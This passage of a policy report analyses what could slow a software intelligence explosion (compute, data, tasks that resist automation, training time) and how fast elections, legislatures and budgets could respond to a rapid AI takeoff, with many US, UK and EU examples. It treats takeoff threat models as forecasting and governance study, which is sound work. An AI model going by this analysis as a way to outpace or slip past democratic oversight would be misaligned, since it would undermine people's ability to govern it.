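Forethought gives two reasons to think that a shortage of chips would not delay research for long. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

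Neither reason is enough if the frontier-experiments version is correct. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the largest models more powerful, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. A company that could learn from models a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number would not keep growing. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments.

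They might do this by fixing bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, or focusing on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

A severe shortage of experiments would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but a takeoff would still happen, only more slowly. Automation would speed up research to a limited degree, and research would then advance at a pace set by the supply of chips, which has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Several years' worth of progress would then take closer to several years.

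### Data

AI companies have relied on text from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

Companies have found a way around this in mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from its successes. The same method suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change an algorithm, run it and measure the result. In fields such as biology, feedback may have to come from slower, noisier and more expensive experiments.

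Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could start improving faster while broad ones improve at their old pace. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a similar concern in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current kinds of AI master tasks whose results can't be scored automatically.

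However, Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of data may never become serious.

A data shortage would probably delay the end of a takeoff more than its beginning. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher years before it had a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI might far surpass people at hacking or mathematics long before it surpassed them that much in general, which would give society more time to respond. Some dangerous abilities would also then arrive early in a long takeoff.

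### Tasks that resist automation

When AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the tasks left to people determine how long the work takes. Automating half of the work makes it twice as fast, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He deliberately chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of AI research and that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on the others.

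Even so, AI automates 99 percent of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation. Most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The date of 99 percent automation depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate each further share of the work. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference because both grow quickly in the model.

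Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research rather than of how long the takeoff will last afterwards. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will develop much better research taste than people, which could make a takeoff faster. In it, tasks that are hard to automate delay the start of a takeoff by years at most.

They could still slow a takeoff that had already begun. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this possibility by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Most earlier models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's best scientists.

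A software intelligence explosion needs AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits the pace of progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. AI does not have to automate every task, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

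Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, used METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the work left for people is shrinking. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that remains for people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power.

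Progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort produces more than a doubling on both measures. Tadepalli's central estimates were:

| Kind of progress | What each doubling of research effort does | Needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Raises the limit that human tasks place on research about 11-fold | More than 2-fold |
| Efficiency | Makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient | More than 2-fold |

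Both estimates are uncertain. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations is more reliable. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

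Tasks that resist automation therefore look like a smaller obstacle than the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run. But the analysis leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it cannot resolve the question Whitfill and Wu raised. It also assumes that METR's test tasks resemble AI research.

Progress could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of building a model than with others, producing what they call growth spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, making that one free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. A takeoff made of such spurts could last for years, and a stall might look like the end of the acceleration.

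Checking AI's work may be especially hard to hand over to AI. METR (2026) explored this in a three-person game about working with future AI agents, whose time horizon was 17 times that of agents in February 2026. The speed-up was only about threefold. The agents could carry out an idea as soon as a player thought of it, so the players spent their time understanding results and checking work. A game this small is weak evidence, but it illustrates how people could slow a company down long after they stop writing code, though a company in a hurry could check less.

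### Steps that take a fixed time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Automated researchers, however clever, have to wait for that training to finish before the new model can help them build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines the shape of an intelligence explosion.

AI improves in steps, but many models treat its progress as continuous, and some of their equations reach infinity within a finite time. Because each step adds a finite amount, actual progress could become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into it. The steps would have to get shorter quickly enough for their total duration to stay finite, no matter how much AI improved at each one.

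Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years as at the start. From then on they become 16 times faster every year, which is still extraordinary progress but at a constant growth rate.

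Ord thinks a real explosion could follow a similar path. Progress would speed up as research moved from human to machine speed, continue at a fast but steady rate once the generation time could shrink no further, then level off as AI approached some ceiling. The ceiling might come from chip design, the limits of neural networks or a lack of training data, and it could be well below the highest physically possible intelligence. If it were low enough, AI would stop improving before it far exceeded human experts, which would rule out a takeoff, at least until somebody found a way past the ceiling.

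A minimum generation time can only lengthen a takeoff. If every generation required a three-month training run, four generations would take at least a year and eight would take at least two. This limits how many generations fit into a given period, but each one could still be a large advance on the last.

Companies could also shorten their training runs. Forethought gives the example of a company that becomes 30 times more efficient at training. It could use part of the gain to finish its runs in a third of the time, and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. Companies would have good reason to choose shorter runs if a new model became outdated within weeks. They could also keep improving a model after its main training run. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

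Ord is more doubtful that such shortcuts can achieve much. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a model good at research, and the gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved.

### Which frictions turn months into years

Forecasters disagree about how much the frictions matter combined. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

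The researchers then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI was already better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The medians rose only to 20.5 and 18 percent. Most participants evidently expected other obstacles to remain, or thought 2029 was too soon. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

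This was a small study, and METR describes its August 2025 results as only suggestive. Since then, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision has risen from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

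Tasks that are hard to automate mostly affect when a takeoff begins. The time needed for training runs could stretch a takeoff from a few months to a year or two. It would probably last much longer than that only if research effort had weak returns, chips for frontier experiments were scarce, or data were scarce for skills that computers cannot easily check. The first two conditions would make progress depend on the supply of chips, and the third would create a delay between automated research and broad superhuman ability.

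The need for frontier experiments may be the easiest of these to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

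## How often do elections come, and how soon do they change who governs?

Americans vote in federal elections every two years, and the winners wait about two months or longer to take office. The United States has almost no way to hold an extra election in between. British, French and German voters usually wait longer between national elections, but their governments can fall at any time, and a successor sometimes takes over within weeks.

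### Terms of office

Every regular federal election fills all 435 House seats. Senators serve six-year terms, and each election fills about a third of Senate seats, so replacing the whole Senate takes three elections spread over four years.

| Institution | Regular term | Can an election come early? |
|---|---|---|
| US House | 2 years | Only for individual vacant seats |
| US Senate | 6 years, with a third of seats every 2 years | Only for individual vacant seats |
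| US president | 4 years | No |
| UK House of Commons | Up to 5 years | Yes, at the prime minister's request |
| German Bundestag | 4 years | Yes, mainly after the chancellor loses a confidence vote |
| French president | 5 years | Only if the office falls vacant |
| French National Assembly | Up to 5 years | Yes, at the president's choice, but not within a year of the last early election |
| European Parliament | 5 years | No |

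Under the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*, a British Parliament dissolves on the fifth anniversary of its first meeting unless dissolved sooner, and the election follows 25 working days later. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives 15 August 2029 as the latest date for the next election, five years and six weeks after the last. Germany's federal election authority, the Bundeswahlleiterin, says a regular election must take place between 46 and 48 months after the Bundestag's term begins.

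Based on term lengths alone, Americans get more chances to vote than most people. Over ten years they vote for the House five times, while British voters may get only about two general elections.

### Waiting to take office

The U.S. Congress's *Joint Resolution Proposing an amendment to the Constitution of the United States* (1933), which became the Twentieth Amendment, ends congressional terms at noon on 3 January and presidential terms at noon on 20 January. Federal elections fall between 2 and 8 November. A new Congress therefore takes office 56 to 62 days after the vote, and a new president 73 to 79 days after. Defeated officials keep all their powers until their terms end.

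A new president once waited four months to take office, and a new Congress waited about a year to meet, according to Senator Robert Byrd's history of the Senate, quoted in Annenberg Classroom's *Twentieth Amendment (1933)*. Today's shorter wait for a new president would still take up more than half of a four-month takeoff.

Voters wait longest when a problem becomes public just after an election. If they learned of it the day after a presidential election, they would wait about 26 months before a House elected in response took office, and more than four years and two months before a president did.

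A new British government can take office the day after an election because one party usually wins a majority and its leader has a team ready. Britain voted on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister the next day.

Where parties must negotiate, the wait can be as long as the American one. Germany voted on 23 February 2025, and the Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz chancellor 72 days later, on 6 May. In France, President Macron appointed a prime minister 60 days after the second round of the 2024 parliamentary election. A new European Commission, the EU's executive, took office almost six months after the European Parliament elections of June 2024.

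### When one election is not enough

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. They gained seven Senate seats, for a total of at least 54, and won about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. About two thirds of senators were not up for election, and neither was President Trump, who can still veto legislation.

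Congress needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and as many as 13 Republican senators to join them. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) warned that voters hoping for quick policy change could be disappointed, because almost any law would still need Trump's support.

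A vote against the governing party can make new laws harder to pass. Before the 2026 election, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. From January, a law on AI will need the agreement of both parties, and neither much wants to give the other a success. Voters who want to replace the president must wait for the 2028 election, whose winner will take office 26 months after the 2026 vote.

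Some powers change hands at once. NPR expects the new majorities to investigate the administration, and Democratic control of the Senate will halt the steady confirmation of Trump's judicial nominees. Congressional committees can also demand documents and testimony from AI companies. The public could then learn of a problem sooner, though these demands would not require a laboratory to change what it does.

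A British general election settles more in one day, because the party that wins a majority in the House of Commons also forms the government, and no separately elected president can veto its bills.

### Elections ahead of schedule

Many democracies can hold elections before the regular date. A British prime minister can ask the king to dissolve Parliament at any time. Every seat in the Commons then becomes vacant, and the vote takes place 25 working days later, according to the House of Commons Library. Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election on 22 May, according to the Institute for Government's *UK General Election Announced for Thursday 4 July* (2024). Polling day was 43 days later.

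A government can also lose control of when an election happens. On 28 March 1979, the House of Commons passed a motion of no confidence in James Callaghan's government by a single vote. The general election came 36 days later, and Margaret Thatcher became prime minister the day after that.

In Germany, the chancellor can ask the Bundestag for a vote of confidence. If the chancellor loses, the president may dissolve the Bundestag within 21 days, and an election must follow within 60 days of the dissolution, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin. The president loses this power if the Bundestag elects a different chancellor first.

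| Case | What started the clock | Days to the vote | Days to a new head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1979 | Lost confidence vote, 28 March | 36 | 37 |
| UK, 2024 | Prime minister's announcement, 22 May | 43 | 44 |
| France, 2024 | President's announcement, 9 June | 28 (second round) | 88 |
| Germany, 2024–25 | Lost confidence vote, 16 December | 69 | 141 |
| UK, 2026 | Prime minister's resignation, 22 June | No general election | 28 |

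These counts leave out the political crisis that came first. Germany's governing coalition broke up 40 days before Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost the confidence vote. Legal rules can also add months. Britain had fixed parliamentary terms between 2011 and 2022, and an early election generally required a vote of no confidence or MPs' approval (Scottish Parliament research service, SPICe Spotlight, 2024). Boris Johnson first asked MPs for an early election on 4 September 2019. They refused several times before passing a special law, and the country voted 99 days after his first request.

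In 2026, Britain's governing Labour Party replaced the prime minister without a general election. Labour suffered heavy losses in local elections in May, and many of its MPs demanded that Keir Starmer resign. In June, Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, won a vacant seat in Parliament in a by-election. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June, and Burnham took office on 20 July. Four of the previous six prime ministers also first took office through party contests, according to the Associated Press' *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026).

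Voters have only an indirect say in a change this fast. Local voters weakened Starmer, and voters in one constituency gave Burnham the seat he needed, but Labour MPs chose the new leader. Ordinary party members did not vote because Burnham was the only candidate with enough nominations. Within a month, a governing party can remove a leader who mishandles AI, if its MPs want to.

Voters cannot call an early national election in any of these countries. The prime minister, chancellor or president usually has to initiate one, and opponents can force one only if they have a majority in parliament. The British law of 2022 bars courts from questioning how ministers and the king use the power to dissolve Parliament. If a government were using AI to entrench itself, whoever could call an early election would have little reason to do so unless they expected to win.

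In France, the president must also wait a year after an early election before dissolving the National Assembly again. When the Assembly removed Prime Minister Michel Barnier in December 2024, President Macron appointed a successor nine days later but could not dissolve the Assembly until the following July.

### Why the United States cannot do the same

The US Constitution fixes the length of federal terms. The president cannot dissolve Congress, and Congress cannot end a presidency by voting no confidence. Congress can change the date of federal elections by law, but even if Americans voted in June instead of November, the winners would not take office until January. Shortening the terms would take a constitutional amendment, which three quarters of the states must approve.

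Congress can impeach and remove a president with a majority in the House and two thirds of the senators present. The vice president then serves out the term, with no new election. France holds a new election when the presidency falls vacant. After President Georges Pompidou died in April 1974, French voters elected a successor within seven weeks.

States hold special elections for vacant House seats, and most governors can temporarily appoint someone to a vacant Senate seat. Special elections can matter when control of a chamber is close, but each changes only one seat. To replace members faster after a catastrophe, federal law generally requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are vacant at once. These procedures only fill vacancies, so they don't remove sitting members who have become unpopular.

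Federal officials cannot be removed through recall elections, in which voters decide whether to end an official's term early, but some states allow recalls of their own officials. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, replaced its governor this way in 2003. Campaigners spent months collecting signatures. The vote came 76 days after officials certified the petition, and the new governor took office 41 days after the vote. A recall could therefore fit within a takeoff of a year, but it would change only a state government.

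British voters can recall an MP, but only after specific triggers, such as a prison sentence or a long suspension from the Commons. A disagreement about AI policy would not qualify. Officials also stop recall petitions close to a general election to avoid a by-election that would soon be redundant, according to the explanatory notes in *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022).

### Using an election to settle one question

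An election can replace a government without correcting any particular policy. It can correct the handling of AI only if voters know about the problem and care enough to base their vote on it. They also need a choice between candidates who would handle it differently, and the winners need the power to act.

In 2026, far more people supported AI regulation than were likely to base their vote on it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI, even if these slowed its development. In an October AP-NORC poll, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy.

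People could name many issues in that poll. When pollsters asked voters to pick only the two most important issues facing the country, 4 percent chose AI and 45 percent chose the cost of living, according to Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The two-issue question is closer to the choice voters make in an election, because a voter who wants strict AI rules but cares more about grocery prices may support a candidate who opposes those rules.

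The parties had not given voters a clear choice either. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked American adults which party they agreed with on 12 issues. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next highest share choosing neither was 33 percent, on the budget deficit.

Some candidates took distinct positions on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). But the two main networks of AI-funded campaign groups, which spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. The networks are Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and Public First,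 which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters who wanted more AI regulation could reasonably have chosen either man, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

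Voters gave a clearer answer when they voted on a single question. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November elections. But these were local votes about construction, and the United States has no national referendum through which voters could set rules for AI research.

A visible disaster could make AI the main issue in a campaign within weeks. The candidates might already be in place by then, because parties choose their nominees months before the general election. The winner of New York's June primary had to wait more than six months to enter Congress, not counting the time needed to join the race. Candidates can change their positions after a primary, but voters who distrust both nominees may have to wait until the next election for a better choice.

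## How long does it take to pass a law or a budget?

Congress can pass a law within days when its leaders agree, but most bills never become law, and many that do take a year or more. Four laws on AI from Washington, California, New York and the European Union took between 9 and 38 months from proposal to signature, and some of the duties they impose start years later. Congress also faces a budget deadline at least once a year, but the federal budget gives it little direct control over privately funded laboratories.

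### From a bill to a federal law

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages, though it warns that many bills follow a different order:

1. Introduction. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so a president who wants a new law needs a member's help.
2. Committee. The chair of the relevant committee decides whether to take up the bill. The committee may hold a hearing, then debates amendments and votes on whether to recommend the bill to the full chamber.
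3. House vote. Most bills that reach the House floor get 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but they need two thirds of the votes. For other bills, the majority party's leaders propose tailored rules of debate, and a simple majority can pass the bill.
4. Senate vote. Senators can prolong debate on almost anything, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.
5. Agreement between the chambers. Both must pass identical text. The second chamber usually accepts what the first one passed, but otherwise they trade amendments or negotiate in a joint committee.
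6. Signature. The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

The Senate is the slowest stage for a bill with determined opponents. To end debate, 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and up to 30 more hours of debate follow. Opponents can force this process twice, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself, which takes more than a week. The president can take another 12 days. So if a bill has 60 supporters in the Senate and both chambers accept the same text, the formal steps need only about three weeks. Congress can also be slow to send the president a bill it has already passed, a delay that the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* examines.

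The Laken Riley Act, which requires the government to detain some immigrants charged with theft and other crimes, took 23 days. A senator introduced it on 6 January 2025, and President Trump signed it on 29 January, nine days into his term, as TIME reported. But the House had passed an earlier version in March 2024, and the Senate, then under Democratic control, did not take it up. The Act passed only after an election changed the Senate majority.

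Most of the delay in passing a law comes from waiting rather than from the formal steps. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and leaders rarely use scarce floor time on a bill that lacks the votes to pass.

### Most bills die, and the survivors pass late

Heidenreich found from official records that only 7 percent of the roughly 15,000 bills and joint resolutions in the 2021 to 2023 Congress received a vote, and 2 percent became law. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) gives a similar figure of about 3 percent for the five Congresses between 2009 and 2019.

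These figures understate how many proposals succeed, because members can insert the text of one bill into another. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) tracked Senate bills that reached the Senate floor in 2017 and 2018. About half went no further, and the Senate sent 44 percent to the House. Another 7 percent advanced as part of larger measures, such as spending packages or the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, usually in December, so supporters of an AI proposal have a regular opportunity to add it to one.

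*118th Congress*, an official list of new laws from the National Archives, shows that successful bills can wait many months. That Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025 and passed 274 laws. President Biden signed only 34 of them in the first year and 138, half of the total, after the end of November 2024. Many of the late ones only named post offices. Congress numbers bills in order of introduction, and based on those numbers, about half of the 138 appear to have been introduced in 2023, at least 11 months before they became law.

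The slowest law on the same list was the Social Security Fairness Act, which a representative introduced in January 2023 and Biden signed almost exactly two years later. The fastest was the American Relief Act, which kept the government funded and took about a day.

Congress often passes many of its laws in a rush at the end of its term. Pew Research Center found that the Congress of 2019 to 2021 passed 44 percent of its laws in its last two months. Much of this rush comes after an election, when defeated members can still vote. A bill addressing a new concern about AI could pass in the rush if it were nearly ready by the autumn, but a concern that emerged in December would probably come too late.

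A bill dies if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term, however far it has advanced. Supporters then have to introduce it again in the next Congress and repeat the votes. This happened to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it without opposition that December, but the House did not vote on it in time. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again in February, and Trump signed it in May. Bills now before Congress, including those on self-improving AI, will die on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then.

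The restart matters little if a bill has broad support and its text is ready, but it matters more if a key sponsor has lost an election, a new committee chair has other priorities, or a takeoff is already under way.

### When legislatures are in session

Congress meets in most months, with a long break in August and another before elections. Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days, while California's legislature meets almost all year, according to LexisNexis' *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills*.

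Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to Quorum's *State Legislatures Are More Productive Than Congress* (2016). The Texas session opens in January and lasts at most 140 days. If a problem became public the day after it ended, the next regular session would be about 19 months away, and a one-year takeoff could begin and end before it opened.

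State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does. Quorum, which sells software for tracking legislation, calculated in *State Legislatures Vs. Congress* (2016, updated 2026) that states enact about 26 percent of their bills and Congress 5.5 percent. The figure for Congress is about twice as high as the others above, so Quorum's method may count laws more generously, but the gap is still large. Short sessions may help, because a fixed closing date forces decisions, though LexisNexis points out that California also passes a high share of its bills.

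Special sessions let legislatures meet outside these calendars. Every state's governor can call one, and in many states legislators can do so themselves. In Texas, only the governor can call one, and the governor also chooses the subjects. In July 2025, Governor Greg Abbott summoned legislators to redraw the state's congressional districts, among other matters. Democratic members left the state for two weeks to prevent a vote, and the first special session ended without a new map. Abbott called a second and signed the map on 29 August, less than six weeks after the first opened.

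The US president can also summon Congress, but no president has done so since Harry Truman in 1948, because Congress is rarely away for long. Legislators called into a special session still need a bill, a majority and an understanding of what an AI company is doing. A governor who opposes action can also decline to call a session.

### The European Union's slower procedure

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. They usually negotiate in private three-way meetings with the Commission.

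In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure (OLP) took 17 months on average when the European Parliament and the Council agreed at the first formal round, or first reading, and 39 months when they needed a second reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, 86 percent of the 415 laws adopted in that term needed only a first reading. Combining the two sources gives an overall average of about 20 months.

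Some laws take far longer, such as a directive on the share of women on company boards that was blocked in the Council for ten years. Laws can also pass much faster under Parliament's urgent procedure, which it used for Brexit, the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

The Commission can also propose economic emergency measures that the Council adopts without Parliament. It made 14 such proposals between 2020 and 2023, compared with five in the previous decade. Members of Parliament objected to the loss of scrutiny, which is part of the shift of power towards the executive that worried Scheuerman.

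An EU proposal can remain pending after an election, unlike an American bill. When Parliament stopped its legislative work before the 2024 elections, 119 proposals were still pending, according to the European Parliament's *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term*. The new Parliament could decide to resume them where its predecessor had stopped.

### Four AI laws from proposal to effect

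Response time includes any wait between signature and legal effect, so this table counts the months from the formal proposal to each.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Duties take effect | Months to signature | Months to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 for individuals, May 2026 for online platforms | 11 | 11 to 23 |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
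| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 22 |
| AI Act (EU) | April 2021 | June 2024 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 | 38 | 45 to 87 |

SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took nine months to become law, but California's effort to regulate these developers began earlier. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked experts for advice. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which at first mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing centre. He added the publishing and reporting requirements in July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill less than three months later.

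Californians got a binding law almost two years after SB 1047 was introduced and less than six months after the July amendments. The longer interval is a better guide to how long a state takes to respond to a new problem, and the shorter one to how quickly it can act once legislators have debated the problem.

New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, about three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with its sponsors and signed it in December. The changes postponed the date it takes effect, so more than half of the 22 months between its introduction and that date come after the signature.

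The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its use is. Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, but the law took more than twice the average time to be signed. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but most of its duties did not yet apply.

AI technology changed while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on such models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same change would take about two months, and legislators could face a new kind of system several times before they finished one law.

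The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament adopted it the following June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the change moved the deadline for most of these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by other safety laws, the duties now begin in August 2028. Rules requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

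The EU passed this amendment far more quickly than the original Act. It faced an approaching deadline, and much of the decision concerned a date. The amendment also restricted the use of AI to make sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, so new prohibitions can pass quickly too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time.

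None of the four laws is designed to stop or slow a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report about it. A government that wanted to control that research would probably need another law, and the time already spent on these four would save only part of the work of passing it.

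### Agency rules take more time

Many laws leave the details to a government agency. A federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final version. For a major rule, a 60-day comment period, two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect can total ten months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and respond to comments.

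In practice the process can take several years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 significant rules in 2009. They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

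Legislators can avoid much of this delay by writing duties into the law itself, as California did in SB 53. They can also let an agency issue a temporary rule first and take comments later. Both require legislators to know in advance what they want companies to do. That is hard when AI is changing quickly, which is also when legislators would most like to leave the details to experts.

### The budget deadline

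The US government's financial year begins on 1 October. Agencies start planning about 18 months earlier, and the president is supposed to send Congress a full proposal in early February. Money for the year that starts in October 2027 depends on plans that agencies began in spring 2026. An agency that suddenly needs hundreds of AI specialists can move some money around, but it would normally have to wait for a later budget to get more. Congress can, however, pass extra funding at any time, and did so within two weeks of a White House request when Covid-19 was spreading in early 2020.

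Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before 1 October each year. It has passed all of them on time only four times in nearly five decades, according to DeSilver's *Congress has long struggled to pass spending bills on time*. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a temporary law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. These laws generally forbid new programmes, so a new AI inspection office might have to wait even if both parties supported it.

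Each continuing resolution adds another deadline on the day it expires. For the year that began in October 2024, Congress faced deadlines on 30 September, 20 December and 14 March. A four-month takeoff that began on a random day would have a one-in-three chance of including 1 October, and a better chance of including some funding deadline in a year like that one. Any year-long takeoff would include at least one funding deadline.

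Deadlines can make Congress act quickly. In December 2024, a bipartisan spending agreement collapsed two days before government funding was due to run out, and the House rejected a replacement the next day. The House then passed the American Relief Act on 20 December, the Senate passed it shortly after midnight, and Biden signed it on 21 December. Funding bills can also include large unrelated measures, as this one did with about $100 billion in disaster aid.

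In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill, using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. The House passed the bill within two weeks, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A proposal that would have blocked laws such as SB 53 came close to passing in under two months. Budget bills can speed up attempts to prevent regulation as well as to impose it.

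### What withholding money can stop

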